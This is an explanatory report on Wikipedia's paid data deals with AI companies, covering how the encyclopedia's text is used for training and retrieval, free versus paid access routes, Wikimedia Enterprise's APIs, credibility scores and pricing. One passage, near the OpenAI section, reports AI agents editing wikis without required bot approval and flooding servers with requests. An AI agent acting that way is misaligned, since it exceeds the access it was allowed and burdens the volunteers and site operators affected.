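# Wikipedia's paid data deals with AI companies

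## What is Wikipedia, and how do AI companies use it?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia without advertising that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger founded it in 2001. Search engines and voice assistants have long used facts from its articles, and chatbots now do too. In January 2026 the nonprofit that runs the site named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as paying customers for its data. All five could copy the articles for free, but they pay partly because of what their products need from an encyclopedia and the condition of the free copies.

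### Volunteers and the Foundation

The volunteers write the articles, argue over them on public discussion pages, and make and enforce most of the rules. One rule is that they should support their statements with published sources. The Wikimedia Foundation, a US charity that Wales set up in 2003, runs the servers, maintains the software (MediaWiki) and raises the money, but does not write or curate the articles. It had about 650 staff and contractors as of 2025. Most of its income comes from small donations, which it asks for by email and in banners on the site. It also sells fast, high-volume access to its data through a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise. The service's financial report for 2024–25 includes a promise that the Foundation's fundraising will always centre on small individual donors.

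In December 2025 Wikipedia had more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, including about 7 million in English, according to *Wikipedia at 25*, a collection of Pew Research Center statistics (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). Over the previous ten years people viewed its pages an average of 508 million times a day, although readership has slipped recently. About half of those views were of the English edition.

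A small group of editors maintains Wikipedia's text for a very large readership, though estimates of the group's size differ. Seets and colleagues give more than 600,000 active users, meaning people with an account and at least one edit in the past 30 days. The Wikimedia Foundation puts the number of volunteers at nearly 265,000 a month. The higher figure may include some people twice, since one person can edit in several languages.

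Software also does some of the editing. In 2024 Wikipedia received an average of 5.7 edits a second, and approved bots made nearly 40% of them. These bots update statistics, repair links and undo vandalism. In a few languages, bots also write articles. The linguist Sverker Johansson built a program called Lsjbot that creates pages in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. The Cebuano Wikipedia now has more articles than any other except English, but few active editors. A company that wants human-checked writing in many languages therefore cannot rely on article counts, which are a poor guide to how much of the text a person has read over.

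### Training, retrieval and structured facts

AI companies use this material to train language models, to look up answers while a user waits, and to supply short facts for voice assistants and search pages.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, using large amounts of text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) in a passage, and a procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely next time. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluently and reproduce many facts, but it does not contain a collection of articles to look things up in. If a volunteer corrects a Wikipedia article after training ends, the model does not change.

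For this purpose, developers value text that people have written, checked and revised through debate, on almost every subject and in many languages. The AI Alliance's *Open Trusted Wikimedia Datasets* says that contributors around the world review and refine the content, which adds quality control. That page promotes the datasets, so its praise is weak evidence. The recipes developers follow are better evidence, and a few developers publish theirs in full.

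One such recipe is for Soofi S, a German and English model that a publicly funded German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every ingredient. English wiki text made up only 0.22% of the mixture for the main phase of training, but the underlying text was just 10 billion tokens long, and the developers scheduled it for five passes. They gave one large set of high-quality web pages three passes and left out a set of two trillion tokens rated "medium" quality. In the next phase, which concentrated their best material, the share of English wiki text rose to 0.32%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, whose design they borrowed, had larger shares in both phases, at 0.6% and then 1.3%.

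These numbers are small for a source with Wikipedia's reputation, partly because an encyclopedia is short next to the whole web. The extra passes suggest that developers rate its text well above an average page. Nobody can tell from a list of training data how much worse a model would be without Wikipedia. Finding out would take a second training run with the wiki text left out.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question, so that the model can base its answer on them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The service rewrites the question into search phrases, so "how old is the new pope?" might become "Leo XIV date of birth". A web search then finds candidate pages, and a ranking program scores them for relevance and credibility. Finally, a language model writes an answer from the selected passages and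 adds citations.

Wikipedia's constant updating matters far more here than in training, because people ask about this week's election or yesterday's death. The footnotes matter as well. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* contrasts Wikipedia, where a reader can generally check a claim against an independent source, with Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia.

Chatbots cite Wikipedia as a source in their answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and recorded the sources each one cited. Wikipedia was the most cited of 7,675 web domains, with about 3.6% of all citations. But the government sites among the 25 most cited domains together drew about twice as many citations, and most domains appeared only once. The questions were all in English, concerned politics, health and the environment,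 and were filtered for relevance to the United States. Wikipedia's share could be quite different for questions about films or medieval history.

Citations are an imperfect measure of use. Nearly 9% of the answers in the audit cited nothing, which Allaham and Diakopoulos attribute to the models' internal knowledge. If Wikipedia contributed to those answers, it did so through training, and users could not have seen it. Liu and colleagues note from earlier studies that even a service that searches the web may visit a page without citing it, or cite a page but make little use of it.

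The oldest of these uses is looking up structured facts. Someone who asks a voice assistant for the pope's birthday wants only a date. Wikipedia offers such facts in the infobox, the table of key details at the top of many articles. Its sister project Wikidata stores each fact as a separate statement that a program can read directly. For example, the pope's birthday is stored as the item "Leo XIV", the property "date of birth" and the value "14 September 1955". The same statement serves every language, so one correction reaches all of them. Search engines use such facts in the panels beside their results.

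This use also affects Wikipedia's traffic. Seets and colleagues had to drop the article on Cleopatra from their list of popular pages because Google's voice assistant offered her name as an example query, which inflated the count. Wikipedia's errors can also reach people through other companies' products. In May 2018, Google's search page labelled the California Republican Party as Nazi, and Google apologised and said the information came from Wikipedia. Readers had far less to judge the claim by in a one-line panel than in an article, where they might have noticed the oddity or looked at the footnotes.

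### Three free routes to the text

Wikipedia's text has an open Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, so anyone may copy and reuse it, including for profit, under certain conditions. According to the AI Alliance, the Foundation's structured datasets have the same licence as the articles they come from.

A company can collect Wikipedia's text by crawler, by API or by dump, and the example of one edited article shows how much the results differ. On 8 May 2025, Catholic cardinals elected Robert Prevost pope, and he took the name Leo XIV. Volunteers rewrote the article about him, which became the most viewed page on English Wikipedia that month, with nearly 13.8 million views. Suppose an AI company wants the new version.

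A crawler, or scraper, is a program that automatically requests web pages in bulk and copies their content. It receives a page much as a browser does, with menus, footnote markers and layout code mixed in with the prose. Its copy is only as current as its last visit. If a cardinal becomes pope and an editor updates his article, a crawler that visits a minute later copies the new version. If the crawler visited the day before and does not return for a month, the company using it has the old version until then.

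How soon a change appears in a chatbot's answers also depends on the chatbot's search system. Liu and colleagues published test posts on public websites and watched for them on ten AI search services. Among the services that cited the posts, the delay ranged from 24 hours to more than five days, though in a separate test one service cited a new page within an hour. Changes to Wikipedia may well appear sooner than these obscure posts on other sites, because programs visit Wikipedia so often. Seets and colleagues count more than 88 billion automated page views of Wikipedia in 2025.

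Crawled pages still need cleaning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this process at scale. The developers started with web pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gathers and gives away. They extracted the readable text from the page code and removed exact copies. Then they searched for near-identical pages and kept the most recently crawled one from each cluster. If an old and a new copy of an article differ in only a few lines, this method may keep only the new one. Both versions may remain if volunteers have completely rewritten the article, and the text may not show which is current.

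An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another in an agreed format. A developer's program can use Wikipedia's public APIs to request an article by name and receive its current text, without the menus, along with details such as the time of the last edit. The updated article on Leo XIV is available almost as soon as the volunteer saves it. No other free method provides a more current or cleaner copy of a single page.

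Collecting the other seven million English articles is harder. The program has to request them one at a time or in small batches, then keep checking the public record of recent changes to see which ones to request again. The text arrives either as page code or in the notation that editors type, so it still needs some cleaning. The API returns each article as it currently stands, so if a vandal has just changed the pope's name, it will return the false name until a volunteer or a bot removes it.

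A dump is a free, downloadable file containing the content of a whole wiki. It suits training because developers want all the content at once, and they can get it without making millions of separate requests. But the Foundation produces dumps at intervals, so the edit about the new pope won't appear until the next one, and the company won't have it until someone there downloads and processes the file.

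The text in a standard article dump takes some effort to process because it is in editors' notation. Double square brackets mark links, and curly brackets call up templates, which are short instructions that MediaWiki turns into readable text when it builds a page. *Olmo 3* used the tool WikiExtractor to strip out the markup, and discarded every document of 25 words or fewer to remove template pages and files that the tool had failed to read. Stripping out markup can also remove facts, such as a birth date, that appear only in a template or table the tool does not convert.

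The age of their copy is more striking. It dated from March 2023, when the future pope was still a bishop in Peru, and the models came out in late 2025. The developers had not been careless about freshness in general, since their web pages ran to the end of 2024. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied just 0.04% of the training text, and most of what an encyclopedia says about chemistry or the Roman Empire holds good for years. (The web pages may have contained further copies of Wikipedia articles, which that percentage would not include.)

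A copy that old would be useless for retrieval. A search service that wants a clean copy of the whole encyclopedia, only minutes behind the volunteers' edits, can build one itself. It has to start from a dump, follow the record of changes, request each changed article through an API and convert the results, and then keep this process running continuously. Alternatively, it can pay Wikimedia Enterprise to do the work.

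## What was announced in January 2026?

On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the Wikimedia Foundation publicly named five more AI companies for the first time as paying customers of Wikimedia Enterprise: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI (a French developer of language models) and Perplexity (a search service that writes out its answers). Amazon and Meta had signed earlier than the other three, though many news reports called the deals new.

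### One birthday, two lists

The Foundation announced the deals in two texts. Its main press release, which RightThisMinute's *25 Yearsofwikipedia* (2026) reproduces, is mostly about celebrations of Wikipedia's 25th birthday, including a video series about eight volunteer editors, a digital "time capsule", an online quiz and a plush toy called Baby Globe. The deals are one item in a list of ways Wikipedia has grown.

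In a separate blog post about its customers, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) announced the five companies "for the first time". It said they were joining existing customers that include Google, the search engine Ecosia, the AI start-ups Nomic, Pleias and ProRata, and a company called Reef Media. The post is partly an advertisement, since it describes the products and ends by inviting readers to sign up or contact the sales team.

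The two texts sort the customers differently, and the difference is the best available evidence of when each company signed.

| Customers | Foundation's press release | Enterprise's blog post | When they signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Existing partner | Already on the roster | 2022 |
| Amazon, Meta | Existing partners | Named for the first time | Before the newer partners; no date given |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Perplexity | New "over the past year" | Named for the first time | Roughly 2025 |
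| Ecosia, Pleias, ProRata | New "over the past year" | Already on the roster | Roughly 2025 |
| Nomic, Reef Media | Not mentioned | Already on the roster | No date given |

The press release lists Ecosia as a new partner, but the blog post lists it as an existing one. Both can be right if the press release sorts companies by when they signed and the blog post sorts them by when their deals became public. Ecosia became a customer within the year, but the Foundation had already made that deal public in 2025, according to *Wikipedia inks AI deals with Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity*, an Associated Press report reproduced on LexisNexis.

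Journalists also reported different totals depending on which text they used. The six in the headline *Six more AI outfits sign for Wikimedia's fastest APIs* are the companies described as new in the press release, which include Ecosia, Pleias and ProRata but not Amazon or Meta. The more common figure of five comes from the blog post.

### When the companies signed

Amazon and Meta did not sign their deals in January 2026, and nothing in either text indicates that Microsoft, Mistral AI or Perplexity did. Enterprise wrote that it had "formalized relationships" with several companies over the past year, so those three could have signed at any time in the roughly twelve months ending on Wikipedia's birthday, including the first two weeks of January.

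Some reporters noticed the problem on the day of the announcement. Roth's article for The Verge, *Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon are paying up for ‘enterprise’ access to Wikipedia* (2026), pointed out that the Foundation listed Amazon and Meta as existing partners although it had never announced them. Reuters' *Wikipedia owner signs on Microsoft, Meta in AI content training deals* (2026) also reported that the Foundation had enlisted those two before Perplexity and Mistral AI. Engadget's *Wikimedia announces AI partners including Meta and Microsoft* called the timeline "a little squirrely".

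Another news report, *Wikimedia Foundation announces new AI partnerships*, puts all five deals within the past year. The blog post can be read the same way, since it mentions the past year just before naming the five companies. The press release is much harder to reconcile with that timing, because it describes the new partners as joining Amazon, Google and Meta. Amazon and Meta must therefore have become partners before the others, but it is unknown whether they did so months or years earlier.

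The dates matter for measuring the deals' effects. If Amazon and Meta were already paying by the middle of 2025, some of their fees are in the Foundation's accounts for 2024–25, and revenue need not have jumped after the announcement. Similarly, a company that switched to the paid service in, say, March 2025 would have changed its scraping then, so comparing Wikipedia's traffic before and after 15 January 2026 would mostly measure the effect of the announcement rather than the deals.

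Readers could not have known about these customers beforehand. Shortly before the birthday, Jimmy Wales, a Foundation board member, told Reuters that Google had signed a deal and that talks with other firms were continuing. LexisNexis' *Wikipedia seeks more AI licensing deals similar to Google tie-up, co-founder says*, which reproduces the interview, mentions no other paying company. But according to the Foundation's January account, Amazon and Meta were already customers.

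### What the Foundation left out

The Foundation did not publish the contracts, and neither text gives their price, how long they last, how much data they cover or which products a company may use the data in. The press release says only that the customers get content "at a volume and speed designed specifically for their needs".

The German news agency dpa, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2026), called the agreements "multi-million dollar deals". Neither of the Foundation's texts gives such a figure, and it is unclear whether the phrase refers to each contract or all of them together. It may be true of the larger contracts, but a start-up such as Pleias is unlikely to pay what Amazon pays.

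The phrase "AI content training deals" in the Reuters headline has a similar weakness. Enterprise wrote that its customers use the service to bring "human-governed knowledge into their platforms at scale", which could mean training, retrieval, fact panels or all three. The Foundation did write that Wikipedia is among the best datasets for training language models, but as a general remark about the encyclopedia. Enterprise's products include a stream of edits as they happen, which is more useful for retrieval than for training.

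The open licence already gives the companies permission to use the articles, so "licensing deal", another common description, wrongly suggests that they were buying that permission. Enterprise described its product as "reliable, high-throughput API access", in other words a delivery service.

### What the companies said

The press release quotes only two customers, and only one of them, Microsoft, is among the five. Tim Frank, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, said the partnership helps people, "and the agents working on their behalf", draw on knowledge they can trust. He also spoke of a "sustainable content ecosystem for the AI internet" in which contributors are valued. He did not name a Microsoft product. His mention of agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks for a user, hints at retrieval more than training, but one phrase in a birthday greeting is weak evidence.

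The other statement came from Bill Gross, the founder of ProRata, who praised Wikipedia's leadership for championing "content quality, validity and transparency". Gross said his company was excited to "continue to support Wikipedia", which is consistent with ProRata having signed earlier. The press release also includes a tribute from the drummer of Hootie & the Blowfish. It has no statements from Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI or Perplexity.

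Perplexity had given Wikipedia editors 2,500 free "Enterprise" seats, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon are paying up for ‘enterprise’ access to Wikipedia* (the same headline as Roth's). These were presumably accounts for Perplexity's own business product, which is also called Enterprise.

The Foundation talked more freely about motives. Lane Becker, its senior director of earned revenue, told Roth that supporting Wikipedia is in every AI company's interest because the projects are "so core to their business". Becker called a new balance with these companies critical to the survival of both sides. This is a sales argument, and a company could accept it and still let its competitors pay, since the articles stay free for all of them.

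Wales appealed to fairness instead. He told the Associated Press that he was glad AI models were trained on Wikipedia, because people had curated it, but that the companies should "chip in" for the costs they cause. Maryana Iskander, then in her last week as the Foundation's chief executive, also pointed to the cost of servers, saying that Wikipedia is free to use "but our infrastructure is not free".

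### How the paid service began

The Foundation was selling data long before chatbots. In the 2000s it charged search engines and other large users for a feed of changes to its wikis, so they could keep their copies current without recrawling every page. They paid for speed and convenience, as Enterprise's customers do now.

In March 2021 the Foundation announced plans for a fuller commercial service, and it launched Wikimedia Enterprise that October. According to *Six more AI outfits sign for Wikimedia's fastest APIs*, it described its intended customers as "a very small handful of heavy for-profit users" and promised that their fees would "feed back into the Wikimedia movement". The January 2026 list has eleven names, several of them start-ups, so the service no longer fits that first description.

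The first two customers became public in June 2022. Google paid for the service, while the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library that preserves old web pages, received it for free.

Training data was probably not what Google wanted from its 2022 contract, although the Reuters interview describes the deal as payment for "training access". The deal came months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had already been showing Wikipedia's facts beside its search results for years. Google may well use the data for its language models now, but the service it first signed up for was designed for search engines and voice assistants.

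More companies followed in 2025, including Ecosia. In November 2025, the Foundation publicly urged AI developers to stop scraping its sites and pay for access through Enterprise. It complained that bots, some of them disguised, were straining its servers and that fewer people were visiting.

The Foundation's licensing business came before both the strain and the appeal. By November 2025, Enterprise was four years old, Google had been a customer for three years, and the Foundation had announced several smaller deals. *Mining the commons*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, credits the appeal to Wales and mistakenly argues that the Foundation began to pursue licensing deals only after it, once the strain had become unsustainable. The strain may have made the Foundation more insistent, and it certainly gave Wales a better argument.

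For the same reason, the January list is a poor measure of whether the appeal worked. If Amazon and Meta were customers before the companies that joined in the past year, they cannot have been responding to the appeal. Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity could have responded to it, but only if they signed in the last two months of that twelve-month period.

The appeal included no explicit legal threat. When Reuters asked whether Wikipedia would sue companies that did not pay, Wales said that he did not know, and that the power to "just shame them" was probably considerable. The birthday announcement applied the same pressure in a friendlier way, since publicly thanking the companies that pay also drew attention to those that don't.

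### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The January list does not include three of the best-known AI developers: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

Companies missing from the roster may still be paying. Enterprise wrote that its roster "includes" the companies it named, so there may be others, and customers may ask to stay anonymous. Amazon and Meta were already paying in December 2025, but a list based on public statements at the time would have left out both. The roster also doesn't cover companies that signed after 15 January 2026.

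OpenAI probably had no contract at the time of the Reuters interview, in which Wales said that donors give money to support Wikipedia, "not to subsidize OpenAI costing us a ton of money". A trustee would be unlikely to say that about a company that was covering those costs. This is an inference from one remark, though, and Wales may have named OpenAI because everyone would recognise it.

Relations between the Foundation and OpenAI did not appear to have improved by the autumn of 2026. On 5 October the Foundation reported that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its servers and edited its wikis without the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026). The Foundation was "deeply concerned" about the effect of such agents on sites like its own (Holt, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized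 activity*, 2026). These reports do not show whether OpenAI was a customer. A company can buy clean data for one product while agents from another part of the business crawl the same site, and OpenAI called incidents of this kind "misaligned agent activity", meaning behaviour it had not intended.

The obstacle to a deal with xAI may be as much personal as commercial. The company launched Grokipedia, its AI-written rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025 with 885,279 articles, according to PPC Land (2026). Wales told the Associated Press that much of it was "just regurgitated Wikipedia". Musk has accused Wikipedia of spreading "propaganda" and urged people to stop donating. A contract with the Foundation would conflict with that campaign, though an encyclopedia that borrows from Wikipedia could clearly use fast updates.

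## What do the companies get for their money?

The Foundation has not published its contracts, but it has published the manual for the service. Customers can choose among three APIs, which deliver the same articles one at a time, as a whole wiki, or as a stream of changes. Free accounts cover much of this, so paying companies are mainly buying fresher data, larger volumes and a promise about reliability.

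### One article, a whole wiki or every change

With the On-demand API, a customer's program sends the name of an article and receives the current version. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Getting Started* uses the article on NASA as its example. The reply comes in JSON, a text format that labels every value, so the program can pick out the summary or the time of the last edit without searching through a web page. A full reply contains the article's text in both editors' notation and HTML, the code that browsers display. The HTML copy keeps facts that come from templates, such as birth dates.

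This API suits a chatbot that checks a fact while the user waits. Wikipedia's public APIs do much the same job for free. Enterprise adds information about each edit and, for paying customers, a higher request limit.

The Snapshot API supplies a whole wiki as one compressed file, with one article per line, which suits training a model or building a search index. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*, the German Wikipedia file of September 2026 held about 3.2 million articles in 35.5 gigabytes. The English file was about 142 gigabytes in August 2025. The files need some cleaning, since up to 1% of the articles may be duplicates and a few may be pages that volunteers have since deleted.

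According to the manual, paying customers get new copies of these files every week or every day, and free accounts get them on the first of each month. But when Wikimedia Enterprise announced its new partners in January 2026, it wrote that it updated the files every hour.

Only paying customers can use the Realtime API, which provides a file of each hour's changes. A company can download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia once and then update it with the hourly files, so its copy is rarely much more than an hour old.

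The Realtime API also offers a continuous stream. The customer's program keeps a connection open, and the service sends a message whenever someone creates, edits or deletes an article. Wikimedia Enterprise's manual, *Realtime API*, reproduces one such message. A volunteer edited the page on a season of the television show MasterChef at 07:23:59, and the service published the change about four and a half seconds later. This is a single example from the seller, so it is little evidence of how fast the service is on busy days.

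The stream carries more than a million events a day across all the wikis, including over 150,000 from English Wikipedia, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Realtime Streaming Updates*. If the connection breaks, the customer can replay anything from the past 48 hours.

### Articles as labelled fields

Even an up-to-date copy of an article is awkward for a program to read. Structured Contents, an optional format for the On-demand and Snapshot APIs, splits the article into labelled parts: summary, infobox, sections, lists, images, tables and references.

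Wikimedia Enterprise's *Structured Contents Initiative* demonstrates Structured Contents with the infobox of the entertainer Josephine Baker. In the notation editors use, her birth date is a template containing the numbers 1906, 06 and 03, and her birthplace is a link on another line. Structured Contents returns a field named "Born" with the value "Freda Josephine McDonald June 3, 1906 St. Louis, Missouri, U.S." This makes the birth information much easier to find, but the name, date and place are now in one string, so a program that needs only the date still has to separate them, and Wikidata is better for that.

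Tables cause scrapers more trouble. If an actor made two films in 1935, an editor may write the year once, in a merged cell that spans both rows. The second row has one fewer cell in the page code, so a simple scraper will shift that row's cells to the left and put the film's title in the "Year" column. Reading the editors' notation instead may not help. English Wikipedia's all-time Olympic medal table is a single template followed by hundreds of values with names such as "gold_USA", with no visible rows or columns.

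Structured Contents converts such tables into rows and headings and gives each one a confidence score. A regular layout might score 0.9, and one with merged cells and uneven columns 0.35. The score measures only the layout, so a neat table of false data could still score very well. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Unlock Wikipedia Tables as Structured JSON*, the service leaves out tables that score below 0.5, a threshold that keeps more than 70% of content tables in the languages the company tested most. The missing tables are the irregular ones, which customers would find hardest to convert themselves.

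Scrapers also tend to lose the connection between a claim and its source. On the page, a small "[4]" follows the claim, and its footnote is far below. A scraper that keeps only the prose may drop both, or leave a stray number in the text. Structured Contents lists the footnotes for each paragraph and stores each source separately, including its title, web address and the date an editor last looked at it.

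Wikimedia Enterprise's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) promotes the links between article text and references as a way for AI models to verify facts "at the sentence level". That seems overstated, because Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* describes the links as working by paragraph. If a paragraph has six sentences and four footnotes, the customer may still have to work out which source supports which sentence.

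Structured Contents is still in beta, and the service-level agreement does not cover it. By October 2026, its whole-wiki files were available in eleven languages, after Japanese and Arabic were added.

### Scores for sources and for edits

Most replies also contain what Enterprise calls credibility signals. Two of them, reference need and reference risk, concern an article's sources.

Reference need estimates how much of an article lacks a citation that it ought to have. If *C* is the number of sentences with a citation and *U* is the number of uncited sentences that need one, the score is

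*U* / (*C* + *U*).

An article with 15 cited sentences and 7 that need a source would score 7/22, or about 0.32. If no sentences needed a source, it would score zero.

Counting cited sentences is easy, but deciding which of the others need a source takes judgement. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues trained a small language model to do this (*Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, 2026). They took 100,000 sentences from "featured" articles, which editors have voted the best on the site, in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They treated sentences with a footnote as examples that need one, and the rest as examples that don't. The model takes as input the sentence, its neighbours, the section title and the language, and estimates whether a careful editor would have added a source.

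The model therefore learns editors' habits, which differ between languages. In most of the ten languages studied, about half the sentences in a typical featured article have a citation, but in German the figure is 23%, partly because German articles often list their sources at the end. A low score may mean something different on German Wikipedia than on English Wikipedia, so the same cut-off may not suit both.

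Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) originally defined reference risk as the proportion of an article's references that are not authoritative. Enterprise's version gives all the references on a page a single score, based on factors such as how likely links to a given website are to remain after later edits.

Neither score helps much in detecting fresh vandalism. If someone changes a politician's year of birth from 1955 to 1855 and leaves the footnote in place, the sentence still has a citation and the source is as reliable as before.

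Wikimedia Enterprise supplies revert risk, a model's estimate of the probability that another editor will undo an edit. It also supplies the editor's experience, a flag for breaking news, and the article's protection status, which is any restriction on who may edit it. Administrators often protect articles on people in the news.

Revert risk can raise false alarms. In Enterprise's sample, an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics has a revert risk of 0.72, and the model predicts that someone will undo it. But the editor had made more than 1,600 edits and described this one as an attempt to simplify an infobox cell. Another volunteer may have undone it, but it does not look like vandalism. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says the signals are "not filters", so the customer has to decide how to use them.

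### Six minutes of vandalism

Suppose someone edits a senator's Wikipedia article to say falsely that she has died, and a volunteer restores the correct text six minutes later. Whether a chatbot's data includes the false version depends on how its maker collects Wikipedia's text.

A chatbot that relies on a monthly dump made on 1 June describes the senator as alive throughout, but it also lacks the accurate information volunteers have added since then. The July dump will contain the repaired article. A dump would include the false death only if the export reached her article during those six minutes, but the error would then stay in the company's copy for a month.

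A crawler that happens to visit at 14:05 copies the false claim that she has died, but one that visits at 14:15 misses it. If the crawler copies the claim, the chatbot may keep repeating it until the crawler's next visit, which could be the next day or several weeks later.

A copy that the company refreshes every hour does better. The file of changes made between 14:00 and 15:00 arrives after the repair, so its newest version of the article is correct. But if the vandal struck at 14:58 and the repair came at 15:04, that file would contain the false report of the senator's death without the repair, and the chatbot would hold that version for about an hour.

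The realtime stream delivers the false claim within seconds and the correction six minutes later. It is the most expensive of the four feeds and the only one almost certain to pick up the vandalism, but it is also the fastest to correct it. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized* confirms that the correction arrives automatically. Customers without the stream have to request the page again, and they first need a reason to suspect it was wrong.

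A cautious customer could use revert risk scores to hold back any edit in the stream that scores above, say, 0.7 for ten minutes. That would probably block the false report of the senator's death. But if the senator really had died, the same rule might delay the news, and it would also have delayed the edit that tidied the Olympics infobox. Ten minutes may be too short on a wiki with few active editors, since vandalism survives much longer in some languages than in others.

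If a vandal posts a senator's home address in an article, volunteers can hide that version from the article's public history. The stream then sends a separate notice so that customers can delete their own copies. The On-demand and Snapshot APIs do not track when versions are hidden.

All this assumes that the company processes updates as quickly as it receives them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, some AI search services took days to pick up a new post. A service that slow would be wasting money on a feed with a four-second delay.

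### Limits and prices

A free account requires an email address but no credit card. Wikimedia Enterprise announced the current allowance of 50,000 article requests a month, ten times the previous one, in *Content related to On-demand API*. The prices below come from an older Wikimedia Enterprise list.

| Product | Free account | Paid account | Older published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand API | 50,000 requests a month, at most 10 a second | Higher limits | From $0.01 a request |
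| Snapshot API | 30 whole files and 1,500 part-files a month, with monthly updates | Weekly or daily updates | From $5 a gigabyte |
| Realtime API | Not available | Stream and hourly files | From $100,000 a year |

The price list shows a free allowance that Wikimedia Enterprise has since replaced twice, so its prices may also be out of date. Enterprise now tells customers to contact its sales team about the Realtime API. Amazon and Google presumably negotiate their own terms anyway.

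At the old price of $5 a gigabyte, one copy of the 142-gigabyte English file would cost about $710, and a new copy every day would cost nearly $260,000 a year. The stream of changes started at less than half that yearly price and covers every language. A company that wants to keep a current copy of the whole encyclopedia would therefore do better to download one free monthly snapshot and pay only for the changes.

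In return for an annual commitment, paying customers also get guaranteed response times for support and a service-level agreement, which the price list gives as 99%. If that figure refers to availability, as it usually does in such agreements, the service could be down for more than three and a half days a year without breaching the agreement. Free accounts include customer support but no guarantee.

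None of these charges is for the text itself, and customers that cancel may keep all the data they have downloaded.

### Free datasets for developers

The Foundation also gives away ready-made files for developers who want to experiment. In September 2024, Enterprise released its structured versions of English and French Wikipedia on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data (Wikimedia Enterprise, *API Changelog*). In April 2025, files in the same two languages became available on Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions (Flynn 2025, *Kaggle and the Wikimedia Foundation are partnering on open data*).

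A student can download these files and start training a small model right away, without an Enterprise account or a program to strip out markup. But Wikimedia Enterprise updates them less often than its own snapshots, and they lack newer features such as parsed references. They are samples of the product, released partly to gather feedback for improving it.

Wikidata has also become easier to obtain. Since September 2026, free Enterprise accounts have included a monthly file of more than 70 million Wikidata items. The file covers people, places and concepts but leaves out about 45 million entries for scholarly articles.

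The Wikidata Embedding Project lets developers search Wikidata's entries by meaning for free. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata, launched it in October 2025. The project makes embeddings of Wikidata's entries, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A conventional Wikidata query requires the exact codes for an item and a property. With embeddings, a program can search for "leader of the Catholic Church" and find the entry for the pope even if that phrase does not appear there. This is useful for retrieval, although the program gets facts and short descriptions rather than an encyclopedia article.

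### Who can manage without paying

The ways of getting Wikipedia's content differ most in how they combine up-to-date content with large volume. Several free ones provide either a current article or the complete encyclopedia, but a company that wants both has to build the software to combine them itself.

| Route | Freshness | Format | Speed and volume | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
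| Crawler | As of the last visit | Page code | Page by page, within limits on bots | None | No fee, but much cleaning |
| Public APIs | Current | Page code or editors' notation | Small batches, within limits | No guarantee | No fee |
| Standard dump | As of the last dump | Editors' notation | Whole wiki at once | No guarantee | No fee, but some cleaning |
| Kaggle or Hugging Face | Older than the monthly snapshots | Labelled fields, in English and French | Whole wiki at once | No guarantee | Free |
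| Free Enterprise account | Current for one article, monthly for a whole wiki | JSON, with labelled fields in beta | Monthly allowance | Help without a guarantee | Free |
| Paid Enterprise account | Seconds with the stream | Same as the free account | Set by contract | Guaranteed response times | Annual contract |

A developer that only trains models has little need to pay. Training takes weeks or months, and the developers of Olmo 3 used a copy of Wikipedia that was more than two years old. A free monthly snapshot is much newer, and its HTML text avoids many of the problems with templates.

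The free account is also enough for a small retrieval service. Its allowance works out to more than 1,600 article requests a day, which might suit a museum's chatbot or a start-up testing an idea. It is impractical for collecting the whole encyclopedia, since requesting all seven million English articles one by one would take almost twelve years.

It cannot keep a large copy current either. A program that requested an article after every change on English Wikipedia would use up the month's allowance in about eight hours. The Wikimedia Foundation offers a free public stream of changes, but intends it for "small scale external tool developers".

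Companies whose products answer questions about current events for millions of people have the engineers to build their own version of the stream from the free parts, and some may prefer to. But the stream's old starting price, $100,000 a year, is probably less than the cost of employing one experienced engineer in the United States to maintain such a system. Wikimedia Enterprise now lists Firecrawl, whose own business is crawling websites for AI developers, among the companies that use its service.

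## May AI companies use Wikipedia without paying?

AI companies may copy Wikipedia's text without paying, because the people who wrote it have given everyone permission. Reusers must credit the source and share any adapted text under the same terms, unless copyright law already allows what they are doing. US courts are still deciding how much the law allows AI companies to copy. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation told one court that training probably needs no permission, but that retrieval probably does.

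### Who owns the articles

Volunteers keep the copyright in what they write, so an article that 300 people have worked on may have 300 copyright owners, many of them known only by a username. When volunteers save an edit, they license it to everyone under CC BY-SA. The Foundation does not own their text and has the same permission to use it as everyone else, so it cannot sell Amazon an exclusive right to the articles or forbid Amazon to use them.

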